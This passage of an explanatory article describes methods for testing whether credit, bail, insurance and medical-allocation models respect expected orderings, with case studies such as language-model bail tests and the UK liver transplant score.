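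Scale is the main difficulty. Two copies of a 50-unit network have 100 units in total, each of which can be on or off, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these in bulk, but not always. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses a more direct construction to prove the known result that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation is therefore quick to confirm once found, but no known method can prove its absence in a reasonable time for every network.

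The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. From any puzzle of a standard type, Wurm builds a network g that is zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and positive somewhere if it has one. Adding one more input t, between 0 and 1, gives

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

When g is zero, M is zero for every t, but when g is positive, M falls as t rises. M is therefore monotone in t only if the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for certifying monotonicity would also give a fast method for solving these puzzles, and nobody knows of one.

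This describes the hardest cases, and a bank's network may be much easier to check. Wurm also notes that the problem is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input can't change the result. Researchers have worked on robustness for years and compare their tools in an annual competition, and those tools can also check monotonicity. Networks with S-shaped activations are even harder to check, which Wurm thinks explains why existing monotonicity checkers either avoid them or don't guarantee finding every violation.

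Checking even a small network can take a while. On a dataset of about 400 cars, Sivaraman and colleagues needed 48 minutes to find the pair of inputs that most violated the ordering for a single feature.

A certificate also covers only one version of the model, so a lender that retrains an ordinary network every quarter would have to run the solver again each time. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) contrasts certifying each version with its own design, which is monotone by construction and so needs no new proof after training.

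However, with a certificate, some later checks need very little computation. The highest risk among applicants with zero to three missed payments, all else equal, must be the risk at three, so a reviewer needs to compute only that one. Alavi and colleagues use the same kind of shortcut to prove that large monotone systems stay safe.

### Boosted trees

Lenders are more likely to use boosted trees than neural networks, but Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) knew of no tool that could automatically check boosted trees for monotonicity. Their paper, *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, presents Vikriti, a tool that searches for a related fault they call a glitch. A glitch is a set of three cases, identical except for one feature, in which the output jumps up and back down, or down and back up, as that feature rises slightly.

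A model that estimates the chance that a breast lump is malignant violated the expected ordering. One of its features measures how many dents the cell outlines have, and more dents usually mean a higher chance of cancer. With the other features fixed at certain values, the estimate dropped sharply and then recovered as this measure rose through a tiny range. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

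A glitch proves that the model is not monotone in either direction, so the auditor doesn't need to know which direction is right. But finding no glitch doesn't prove that the model respects the ordering. If a model predicted steadily lower risk with every missed payment, it would have no glitch in that feature but would violate the ordering for everybody.

Vikriti uses a mixed-integer program with three copies of the model. Chandra and colleagues prove that the search is NP-complete even when no tree is more than four levels deep, so it will fail on some models. It worked on most of the models they tried, and could usually handle up to 1,000 trees with hundreds of features in about an hour and a half. For one model with 22 features, the program took about 29 seconds per feature on average, whereas Z3, the logic solver that Sharma and Wehrheim used, timed out on all 22. Monotonicity involves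 two cases instead of three, so the same approach should also be able to produce certificates for boosted trees.

Unlike random tests on real applicants, solvers search every combination of inputs, so they may return an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The auditor can add conditions to exclude such applicants, but someone must first identify the impossible combinations.

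### Repairing a model with counterexamples

Sivaraman and colleagues also use the solver to correct a model's predictions. Their upper envelope replaces each score with the highest score the model gives to any case at or below it in the ordering:

fᵘ(x) = max f(x′) over all x′ ≤ x.

For the applicant whose risk scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the upper envelope is 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The lower envelope gives each case the lowest score found at that case or any case above it in the ordering, so it is 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

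The upper envelope is always monotone, even when the original model is not. If x ≤ x′, every case at or below x is also at or below x′. The maximum for x′ is therefore taken over all the cases used for x, and possibly more, so it cannot be smaller. With several ordered features, the search has to vary all of them together, because combining separate searches for each feature can leave violations.

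Computing an envelope is much easier than certifying the model, because the applicant is fixed and the solver varies only the ordered features. In the car example, computing the envelope added a few seconds to each prediction, and larger networks took longer. Accuracy hardly changed. Sivaraman and colleagues chose whichever envelope fitted the training data better. A lender might prefer the lower envelope for a risk score, because it never raises an applicant's risk above the model's estimate.

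Training can also use counterexamples. For each training case, a solver finds the worst violations of the ordering above and below it. If the model predicts a number, the new target for the case and its counterexamples is the average of their predictions. If the model predicts a class, the counterexamples get the same label as the training case. The network then trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats.

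The extra training removed an average of 62% of the counterexamples on test data. It doesn't guarantee monotonicity, so Sivaraman and colleagues combine it with the envelope. In predicting Boston house prices, it also cut the average squared error from 14.4 to 11.7, but results varied by more than two points between splits of the data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Christakis and colleagues tried something similar with the moon-landing game. They started some training games from positions in which the model had broken a rule. In eight of ten training runs, the best version of the model had fewer violations than under ordinary training, and in the other two it had the same number.

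### Language models

Since a solver can take most of an hour on a small network, it is unlikely to certify a language model, so the auditor has to rely on tests. The logic of these tests is the same as before, but they are harder to carry out. A language model reads a case as text, so the auditor has to make sure that the edited text describes a worse case. The model may also give a different answer each time, so the auditor has to make sure that a difference in the answers is more than chance.

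Adding a conviction to a table of features means changing one number, but adding it to a written file can change several things at once. A burglary conviction from 2019 implies that the defendant was out of prison at some point before then. It also makes the file longer and may contradict a summary that still mentions two convictions. If the model then recommends release, the contradiction may be the cause.

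Christakis and colleagues tested a program that classified hotel reviews as positive or negative. Guests had written their praise and complaints in separate sections. One rule required that adding the complaints from another review not make the verdict more positive. Three similar rules covered adding praise and deleting either section. The program broke all four rules, with an average of 3,288 distinct violations in 20,000 tests. Some of these violations may come from faults in the edits rather than in the program. If a guest wrote "nothing, we loved it" under complaints, adding that text would make a review more positive.

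A template prevents many such problems. The auditor writes the file as a fixed list of facts and changes one entry, along with any totals that depend on it. People who don't know the purpose of the test can then read both versions and say which case is worse and what else has changed.

The auditor can also make a dummy edit by adding a line that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a hearing moved to another room, with the same length and position as the added conviction. If this changes the answers as much as the conviction did, the cause may be the length or layout of the file. Trying several wordings of the same conviction shows whether the model is reacting to the fact or to a phrase. Another test is to delete a conviction from a real file, as Christakis and colleagues did when they wrote rules for both more and fewer felonies.

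The other problem is that a model's output can vary by chance between runs. Suppose a model recommends release for a defendant 60% of the time, and 50% of the time after the auditor adds a conviction. On average it respects the ordering. But if the auditor runs each version once, the model will recommend detention for the lighter record and release for the heavier one in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of comparisons.

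To separate noise from a violation, the auditor has to run each version many times and compare the release rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂ over n runs each, the standard error of their difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Suppose the model releases the defendant with the lighter record in 12 of 20 runs and the one with the heavier record in 15 of 20. The difference is 15 percentage points in the wrong direction, but the standard error is also about 15 points, so chance could easily explain it. If the release rates were the same over 200 runs each (120 and 150 releases), the standard error would be under 5 points and chance would be a poor explanation.

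Testing many pairs brings back the problem of false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 pairs and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, up to about 50 will look like violations even if none are. To correct for this, the auditor can rerun the suspicious pairs and judge them only on the new answers, with a stricter threshold.

Sometimes the auditor can remove the noise instead of averaging it out. In the moon-landing test, Christakis and colleagues used the same ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the game's chance events, for both starting positions, so that bad luck could not make the easier game harder. Fixing the seed helps less with a language model, because an edit to the file can change the probability of every word that follows. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the possible answers, the auditor can compare them directly. This is harder when the model writes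 out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happens to write.

Averages also miss wrong orderings between individual defendants, who get only one answer each. In the example with release rates of 60% and 50%, the model has no violation on average, but one in five such pairs of defendants would come out in the wrong order. An audit should report both the average violation and the share of pairs in the wrong order.

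### What an affected person can detect

A rejected applicant usually can't run thousands of tests. At best, the lender explains the individual decision. A common method for this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which generates cases similar to the applicant's, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula g that gives every feature a weight. A positive weight means the output tends to rise with that feature among cases similar to the applicant's.

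If a feature should raise the output but has a negative weight, the applicant may suspect a violation. The weight alone doesn't prove one, because the formula may fit the model badly. Freiesleben and colleagues work out how good the fit has to be. If wₖ is the weight of feature k, the condition is

average of (g(x) − f(x))² < wₖ² × variance of xₖ,

with both the average and the variance taken over the generated cases. If this holds, the ordering is correct, and LIME varies the features independently and only within a small neighbourhood of the applicant, then the model's estimate is wrong somewhere in that neighbourhood.

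The proof uses the fact that, among functions that never fall, the closest fit to a falling line is a constant at the line's average height. The average squared error of that fit equals the right-hand side. If the formula fits the model more closely than that, the model must fall somewhere in the neighbourhood.

Suppose that in LIME's formula, predicted default risk falls by 0.004 for each extra percentage point of debt ratio, and the generated cases have a standard deviation of 5 points. Multiplying these gives 0.02, so the square root of the formula's average squared error must be below 0.02. If it is 0.03, the negative weight does not prove a violation. To check the condition, an applicant would therefore need the lender to disclose the error and how it generated the cases, as well as the weights.

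Even a proven violation may not affect any nearby decision. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, the true probability of a good outcome is x, for a feature between 0 and 1. The model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. Suppose a lender uses this model with an approval threshold of 0.5. An applicant at x = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, although the true probability is 0.6. LIME fits the model perfectly there and gives the feature a weight of −2, so the model certainly violates the ordering. The lender is still right to approve this applicant, and makes the right decision for everyone whose x is within 0.1 of theirs.

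They also trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME correctly gave the requested amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for more helped. The tree was less accurate (68%) than approving everybody would have been (about 70%), so a bank's model might not fail so visibly.

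In that case the applicant wouldn't have needed LIME, because the two amounts are a counterexample. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people try different inputs in the model used to judge them. An applicant could then plot their individual curve and look for such a pair directly.

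## Violations found in bail, credit and insurance decisions

Researchers have mostly looked for ordering violations in models that they trained themselves or could query easily. Those tests show what can go wrong, but the models tested didn't decide anybody's bail, loan or premium. The best evidence about commercial models comes from Nevada's insurance regulator, which can refuse to approve a model until it has seen how the model works.

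### Bail decisions by a language model

Fluri and colleagues ran their bail test in 2023 on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. They took 1,560 defendants from records collected by the news organisation ProPublica to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. For each defendant, they wrote five variants with a worse record and five with a better one. Each variant changed one or two of four facts: the charge, the number of prior crimes, and the numbers of juvenile felony and juvenile misdemeanour charges. They listed these facts in the prompt with the defendant's age and sex, and told the model to reason before answering yes or no.

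At the least random setting, the model's answers moved the wrong way for 78 defendants (5%). This count includes partial shifts, such as a move from "no" to "undecided" after the record got worse. Only 10 defendants (0.6%) had an outright reversal. For three of them, the model refused bail at first but granted it on a worse record. For the other seven, it went from granting bail to refusing it, presumably on a better record. At a more random setting, the answers moved the wrong way for 21 defendants, two of whom (0.1% of all defendants) had an outright reversal.

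The 5% is the share of defendants with at least one violation. Each defendant had ten variants, for a total of 15,600 comparisons. If each of the 78 defendants had only one bad variant, the violation rate per comparison was 0.5%. Two auditors could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of ten for the same model and answers, depending on whether they count defendants or comparisons.

Some of the violations may also be due to chance. In Fluri and colleagues' forecasting tests of the model, randomness explained less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies between rewordings of a question. The share could differ for bail, where even a little randomness matters because there were only ten outright reversals.

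They attribute the low rate to the short files, which let the model apply a simple rule. The model did much worse on forecasts that can only move one way over time, such as sporting records, with large violations on 42% of questions, compared with 16% for GPT-4. Real case files are also much harder to test than a template. In a separate experiment, a smaller language model predicted whether a country had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Half of its "no violation" predictions reversed after a rewording of the single fact it weighted most. An auditor testing files like these would struggle to separate the effect of a worse record from the effect of its wording.

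No one seems to have published a rerun of the bail test on models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4's better forecasts suggest that newer models would have fewer violations, but this is a guess because forecasting is a different task from deciding bail.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) uses regressions to find which labels attached to a Chinese court case go with longer or shorter prison sentences predicted by a language model. For one model, GLM-4, 24 of 65 labels had a statistically significant association, when chance alone would produce six or seven. These associations can reveal bias, but they don't show whether the model gives the same defendant a longer sentence for a more serious crime. A test of that would need a single scale for all punishments, which the study provides by counting life imprisonment as 400 months and an immediate death sentence as 600.

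*JPO* (2026), a method for training models to predict criminal judgments, scores a sentence by whether it is plausible for the charge. Suppose thefts usually bring 6 to 36 months. If a model gave 30 months for stealing a bicycle and 10 for stealing a lorry, both sentences would fall within that range, so the score could miss that the lesser theft got the longer sentence.

### Models trained on COMPAS data

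Christakis and colleagues trained two simpler models, a small neural network and a decision tree, on the COMPAS dataset to sort defendants into low, medium and high risk. They then tested both models against 12 rules they had written about criminal records. The network broke seven and the tree broke six. The table gives the average number of distinct violations in 5,000 tests for the eight rules about numbers of offences.

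| Change to the record | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| More felonies | 42.9 | 3.5 |
| Fewer felonies | 0 | 0 |
| More misdemeanours | 619.7 | 0 |
| Fewer misdemeanours | 4.0 | 0 |
| More prior offences | 0.5 | 90.0 |
| Fewer prior offences | 0 | 97.2 |
| More offences of other kinds | 289.0 | 91.1 |
| Fewer offences of other kinds | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The two models were about equally accurate (74% and 72%), but they differed in which inputs caused violations. Adding misdemeanours lowered the network's risk level in about 12% of tests and never lowered the tree's. Prior offences caused almost no violations in the network but a small, steady number in the tree. So an auditor can't infer from one model's results, or from its accuracy, which rules another model will break.

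The network produced far more violations when offences were added than when they were removed. This is probably because adding several offences at once often creates a record unlike any in the training data, and nothing constrains the model's predictions for such records to be monotonic.

On the same kind of data, Alif and Afrin found that their unconstrained networks had at least one wrong slope for 61% of the defendants in the test data and on 87% of all possible inputs. These figures aren't comparable with the 12%, because Alif and Afrin counted any defendant whose underlying score fell even slightly as one of four offence counts rose. Christakis and colleagues counted only changes large enough to move somebody to a lower risk category.

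On 46% of possible inputs, however, the wrong slope was steep enough that raising an offence count by one standard deviation would cut the predicted odds of reoffending by about 10% or more, if the slope held over that distance. The 61% figure also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over five runs. Training the same network twice could therefore produce one version with few violations among real defendants and another with violations for most of them. After the first few rounds, violations became more common as training continued, even where accuracy had stopped improving.

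These are research models, so violations in them are not evidence of violations in COMPAS. ProPublica's data include the scores COMPAS gave real defendants, so anyone can check whether scores rise with prior offences on average. But defendants with more prior offences also differ in age and many other ways, and COMPAS uses questionnaire answers that the public data leave out. A proper ordering test would therefore require access to the tool.

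### Credit models on public data

Credit models trained without constraints also break the expected orderings, as Chen and Ye found with payment delays in the Taiwanese data. Christakis and colleagues also tested a network and a tree on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and each broke six of ten rules. With the network, improving an applicant's credit history made approval less likely in about 2.5% of tests, and worsening it made approval more likely in about 1.6%. The tree's main violation was that requesting a larger loan made approval more likely, which happened in about 2.4% of tests. Freiesleben and colleagues found the same violation in their own tree.

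On the same dataset, Alif and Afrin required the chance of a good credit rating to fall as the loan's size or length increased. Their networks violated this requirement for only 2% of test applicants and on 7% of possible inputs, and the slope was clearly wrong on 0.4% of inputs. Violations may be rarer here than for the defendants because every loan has a size and a length, while most defendants have no juvenile record, which leaves the network few examples of juvenile offences to learn from.

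An auditor can also report a violation where there is none. Poretschkin exempts zero from the ordering for both mortgages and open loans in general. If an auditor added a first mortgage to somebody's record and the predicted risk fell, the lender may have intended that result.

Much of this research relies on a handful of old datasets. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* uses five typical ones, with between 8 and 64 features each, including the German applicants, published in 1994, and more than a million US loans made between 2007 and 2018. Models trained on these datasets can show that a type of software is prone to violations, but not whether a bank's own model has them, because that model uses other data and goes through reviews that research models don't.

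Very little is public about the scores that lenders use. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes deployed credit scoring as already monotone and calls the constraint "normative rather than statistical." This agrees with what Equifax and FICO write about their methods, but the paper describes industry practice and does not audit it. Borrowers can often see their own score, but they can't rerun the lender's model with one more late payment on file.

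### Language models given loan files

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, for racial bias in mortgage decisions. They gave it 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. To check that the model understood credit risk, they also plotted the average approval rate against the applicant's credit score. Above a score of about 600, the approval rate rose steadily, as it should.

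The average result is reassuring, but it isn't an ordering test, because a higher score could still have hurt some applicants. The study had 20 score bands, so 20 queries would show how the model's output varies with score for any one applicant.

Changing the applicant's name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, with 12 favouring the typically White name and 10 the typically Black one. This gives a rough idea of how many reversals to expect from details that shouldn't matter, so an ordering test on this model should include a few irrelevant edits for comparison. The version of Gemma that Google had not yet trained to follow instructions approved every application, so its decisions would have passed any ordering check.

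In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's income level and minority share. The largest gap was in New York, where one of the Llama models denied 54.7% of applications when the file described a heavily Hispanic neighbourhood, but 34.0% of the same applications when it described a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level.

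Switching the applicant's neighbourhood tests equal treatment, so the model's output should not change. Raising the applicant's debt ratio instead would make the same design an ordering test. Neither study tested a system that a lender uses. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models are not standard as standalone credit models and usually predict less well than established methods on tabular data.

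### Remedies for complaints

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes closer to an ordering test on free text. Priest took complaints about financial companies from the CFPB's public database and asked three models to choose a remedy: no action (tier 0), a correction without payment (tier 1) or money (tier 2). The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, which gives a probability for each tier. Priest used Jev's probabilities to calculate an expected tier.

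Priest mainly studied writing style, but also had to check that the facts of a complaint affected the models' outputs. GPT-4o-mini wrote a stronger and a weaker version of each of 200 complaints. The stronger version added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. In the weaker one, the problem was the customer's own mistake or followed from terms the customer had agreed to.

| Model | Average change, stronger version | Share that moved up | Average change, weaker version |
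|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.17 tiers | 89% | −0.41 tiers |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.89 tiers | 69% | −0.39 tiers |
| Jev (expected tier) | +0.76 tiers | 98% | −0.30 tiers |

On average, all three models moved the right way. Priest doesn't report how many complaints moved the wrong way, but the results show that at most 11% of the strengthened complaints got a lower tier from GPT-4o-mini, 31% from GPT-5-mini and 2% from Jev. The true figures for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are probably well below these limits, because the limits also count complaints that stayed at the same tier, and a complaint that already earned money couldn't move up.

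For GPT-4o-mini, the monetary awards give a tighter limit. It awarded money to the stronger versions more often than to the weaker ones, by 91.5 percentage points. Let r be the share of complaints for which only the stronger version got money, and w the share for which only the weaker one did. Then

r − w = 0.915 and r + w ≤ 1, so w ≤ 0.0425.

At most 8 of the 200 customers would have got money by admitting fault and nothing by proving that the bank was wrong.

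Even a few such cases might come from the wording. When Priest had complaints rewritten in different styles, with instructions to keep every fact, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. The edits that weakened complaints also changed more than the facts, because they made the complaints seem less confident and less coherent. Multiplying every dollar amount in a complaint by ten raised the chance of being awarded money by 4 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the model. This was an experiment on commercially available models, not an audit of a company's complaints department.

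### Reversed factors in insurance models

Nevada's insurance regulator must approve personal insurance rates, and insurers have to file the models behind them. In June 2009 the regulator began a thorough review of every known model in the state that uses credit records to help price insurance. Insurers wanted to use these models or were probably already using them. Gennady Stolyarov, the regulator's lead actuary for property and casualty insurance, writes in *Review of Predictive Models* that 35 models were reviewed and many of them had to be revised.

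Stolyarov lists treatments that the regulator found in these reviews and considers unfairly discriminatory. One "rewards late payments / delinquencies / collections and penalizes their absence," which is the clearest evidence that commercial models have contained reversed factors. Others penalized people for paying off a loan or buying a car without one, or charged people who owed nothing on an open credit card more than people with card debt.

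Nevada also objected to models that treated a customer with no information about foreclosures worse than one with a known foreclosure. The objection in effect gives missing values a place in the ordering, since a model may not penalize them more than the worst known value.

The regulator also objects to treating people with little or no credit history as worse than neutral, which lenders allow when they exempt a value of zero from their monotonic orderings. Both positions can be reasonable, because lenders predict missed repayments and insurers predict claims, but a Nevada insurance score that copied the lenders' practice could be rejected.

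The list is limited as evidence because Stolyarov doesn't name the models, say how many had each fault or give the effect on premiums. The regulator also couldn't rerun the insurers' statistical methods. It checked the treatment of variables one at a time against claims data, using a spreadsheet and a graphing calculator.

A model can have a reversed variable and still charge some customers more for paying late. Suppose it adds 30% to the premium of anyone who has ever paid late and takes off 10% for a late payment in the past year. A customer's first late payment triggers both adjustments and raises the premium by 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). But a customer whose only late payment was five years ago would save 10% by paying late again, which is an ordering violation. A reviewer who looked at each variable separately would find it, but one who only compared customers with and without late payments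 might not.

### The clean driver and the drunk driver

Consumer groups in the US have a different complaint about credit-based pricing. They object that a driver with a clean record and poor credit can pay more than one with good credit and a conviction for drunk driving. Suppose an insurer charges these premiums:

| | Good credit | Poor credit |
|---|---|---|
| No conviction | $1,000 | $2,000 |
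| Drunk-driving conviction | $1,800 | $3,600 |

The clean driver with poor credit pays $200 more than the convicted driver with good credit. This is not an ordering violation, because each driver is worse than the other on one feature. A conviction raises the premium whatever the driver's credit, and poor credit raises it whatever the driver's record, so the table is monotone in both features and would pass an ordering check.

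People object to the weight of credit relative to drunk driving. As in pairwise monotonicity, this objection can be written as a rule comparing two features, which requires a drunk-driving conviction to raise the premium at least as much as poor credit does. This table breaks that rule. The insurer could comply by doubling the premium for a conviction or by adding no more than 80% for poor credit.

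Whether to adopt such a rule depends on what a premium is for. An insurer can argue that premiums should match expected claims, and that if its data support both factors, the clean driver with poor credit costs more to insure. The critics can answer that car insurance should depend mainly on how people drive, and that drunk driving is a dangerous choice, while poor credit may result from an illness or a lost job.

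Nevada's review wouldn't settle this, because it judges each variable separately. Stolyarov asks whether a variable rewards or penalizes responsible behaviour, and whether the regulator could defend how that variable is used to an affected customer or a legislator. Surcharges for late payments and for drunk driving both penalize irresponsible behaviour, so each could pass, even if the customer with the clean driving record never accepts the total premium.

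## Violations found in medical triage and organ allocation

NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's organ donation service, has published the coefficients of the score it uses to offer livers to patients. The score violated an ordering during its first years of use.

### How the liver score works

Until March 2018, a donated liver in the UK went to a regional transplant centre, which chose a patient according to need. The National Liver Offering Scheme then replaced this with a single national list for most livers from brain-dead donors. For each liver, software gives every compatible patient a Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

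NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, defines the score as

benefit = M₂ − M₁.

M₂ is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years with that liver, and M₁ is the same prediction without a transplant. A patient predicted to live 4.5 of those five years with the liver and 1.5 without it scores 3.

All else equal, a sicker patient should not have a longer predicted survival without a transplant (M₁). The score itself need not move in one direction as illness worsens, because illness can reduce both terms. If a second disease cuts M₁ from 2 years to 1.5 and M₂ from 4.5 to 3.5, the benefit falls from 2.5 years to 2, even though the patient needs a liver more. An auditor therefore has to check M₁ and M₂ separately.

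### Cancer and predicted survival

Attia, Rowe and Harrison reported in a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that M₁ broke this ordering. With everything else equal, the model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than a patient without it. A higher M₁ means a lower score, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

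The service simulated a year of the scheme with 1,194 patient registrations, 21% of them for liver cancer. A cancer patient ranked first for only 26 of about 556 livers, or 5%, according to the results paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021).

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that the coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because none of them stood for cancer. The score uses one regression for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. Each predicts the share of similar patients still alive after time t as

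S(t) = S₀(t)ʳ,

where S₀ is the survival curve of a reference patient and r is the patient's death rate relative to that reference. The coefficients determine r. Switching a patient between the regressions also replaces the whole reference curve, and that change appears in no coefficient. Suppose 70% of reference patients without cancer survive a year, against 85% of those with it. A patient with r = 1 in both regressions would then gain 15 percentage points of predicted survival by developing cancer.

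The coefficients in the cancer regression mostly looked sensible. For example, each extra centimetre of tumour multiplied the death rate by 1.21. But a careful reader could have found one small reversal. Compared with having one tumour, having two multiplied the death rate by 1.21, but having three or more multiplied it by only 1.01, so a third tumour improved a patient's predicted survival. Only 62 patients had three or more tumours, so chance could easily explain the 1.01 figure.

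The larger reversal depended on the developers' choice of reference year. Both regressions adjusted for the year a patient joined the list, and the developers had to pick one year as the reference for new patients. They picked the earliest, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. But in the cancer regression, patients who joined in 2011 had 2.56 times the death rate of those who joined in 2009. When the service reran the simulation with 2011 as the cancer reference year, using the same data and coefficients, cancer patients came first for 104 livers instead of 26.

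The two groups of patients also differed. The service's data show that the cancer patients were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, although Narayanan and colleagues suggest that they may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Their livers did work better. Their median level of bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21 against 57, and three quarters of them had a level below 35. When an auditor applies the cancer regression to a typical patient without cancer, the prediction is therefore for a kind of patient who was rare in the data used to fit that regression.

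### The reply and the revision

Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj's group argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify a low score for some cancer patients, but it doesn't explain the violation. A stable liver shows in the blood results, which the comparison holds fixed, and the return of cancer after a transplant would justify lowering M₂ but not raising M₁.

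Defenders also argue that the scheme saved lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include developers of the scheme, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, with no harm to survival after transplant. But the scheme also replaced regional lists with national ones at the same time, so the score may not explain the whole fall. Deaths could also fall overall even if a reversal harmed one group, and those two years were within the period when cancer patients rarely got livers through the score.

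A working group of the service's liver advisers recommended a revision in November 2021. Few patients wait longer than two years, so there was little data for years three to five of the survival curves. The group replaced both waiting-list reference curves with new ones built from published death rates, which it considered more clinically plausible. In simulations of the recommended version, cancer patients ranked first for 15% of livers. The service updated the score on 4 October 2022.

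The correction reduced total patient survival, the scheme's own measure of benefit. Simulations using one of the new waiting-list models estimated 4,086 patient-years of survival under the old score and 3,886 under the recommended one, about 5% fewer. The group had rejected every version that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers, so it was considering fair access as well as total benefit. It also judged the revision by results for groups of patients. The score still uses separate regressions, so a cancer diagnosis could still raise the predicted survival of a patient with an unusual combination of blood results. Running individual patients' files through the other regression would show whether this happens.

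The revision also introduced a new reversal. In the updated regression for patients without cancer, being in hospital multiplied the death rate by 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.97), compared with 0.98 before. A patient ill enough to be in hospital was therefore predicted to live longer than an outpatient with the same blood results, which lowered the hospital patient's score. On 23 May 2023 the service set this coefficient to zero, so being in hospital no longer affects the prediction. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, written in October 2025, records the change but gives no reason for it.

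The scheme was still running then. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list had ranged from 6% to 12% since 2018, compared with 10% to 11% before. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), which responded to an official review of the scheme, patient groups asked for the calculation to be peer reviewed and published in a form the public can understand. NHS Blood and Transplant has since announced in its *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review is complete. Ian Rowe, one of the critics who reported the cancer reversal, is to help lead the changes.

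### Age and the five-year limit

The patient groups also asked for a review of how the score treats age, which is a different kind of complaint. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had used a public web calculator and discovered how the score treated younger patients. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

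Narayanan and colleagues trace this to the five-year limit. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so M₂ is roughly 4.5 years for most groups. The score is then close to 4.5 − M₁, so it mainly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a liver. A 62-year-old who would live one year without a transplant would score 3.5, while a 30-year-old who would live 2.5 years would score 2. If the transplant would let the older patient live 15 years and the younger one 40, the lifetime gains would be 14 years and 37.5 years, and ranking by lifetime gain would put the younger patient first.

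Whether this breaks an ordering depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure gain over a whole life, a younger patient should usually score at least as high as an older one with the same blood results, and the score violates that rule. In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group argued for counting lifetime gain. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available, and the scheme never adopted an ordering by age. Its stated aim is five-year benefit, so a higher score for the older patient is correct if the predictions are correct.

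Trivedi's complaint, like the one about the clean driver and the drunk driver, is about how much one feature weighs against another. It doesn't describe an ordering violation either. A 30-year-old whose liver gets worse may still gain points, just not enough to overtake older patients.

In the original waiting-list regression for patients without cancer, the predicted death rate falls with age and then rises. The linear age term multiplies the rate by 0.85 for each year of age, while the age-squared term increases it. The service's published table rounds the squared term's multiplier to 1.00, so readers can't calculate the age at which the rate starts to rise.

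### When treatment hides the risk

Narayanan and colleagues compare the cancer reversal with an older, better-known case. Decades ago, a model trained on hospital data predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications than those without. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the better treatment more than offset their extra risk.

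The model therefore predicted these patients' outcomes accurately under existing care, but not what would happen without it. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept the risk low. The researchers noticed the problem in time, and the case is now a standard argument for models whose coefficients people can read. A monotonicity constraint would have stopped the model from lowering its risk prediction because of asthma, but the data would still have understated the danger.

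The same thing can happen along a numerical scale. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises smoothly with some blood measurement and reaches 10% at a reading of 100. Doctors treat everyone at 100 or above, and treatment halves the risk. The recorded death rate then rises to almost 10% just below 100, drops to 5% at 100, and rises again from there. An accurate model will learn the drop, and every individual curve that crosses 100 will contain an ordering violation. Patients just above the threshold will look safer than those just below it, although they are the ones who need treatment.

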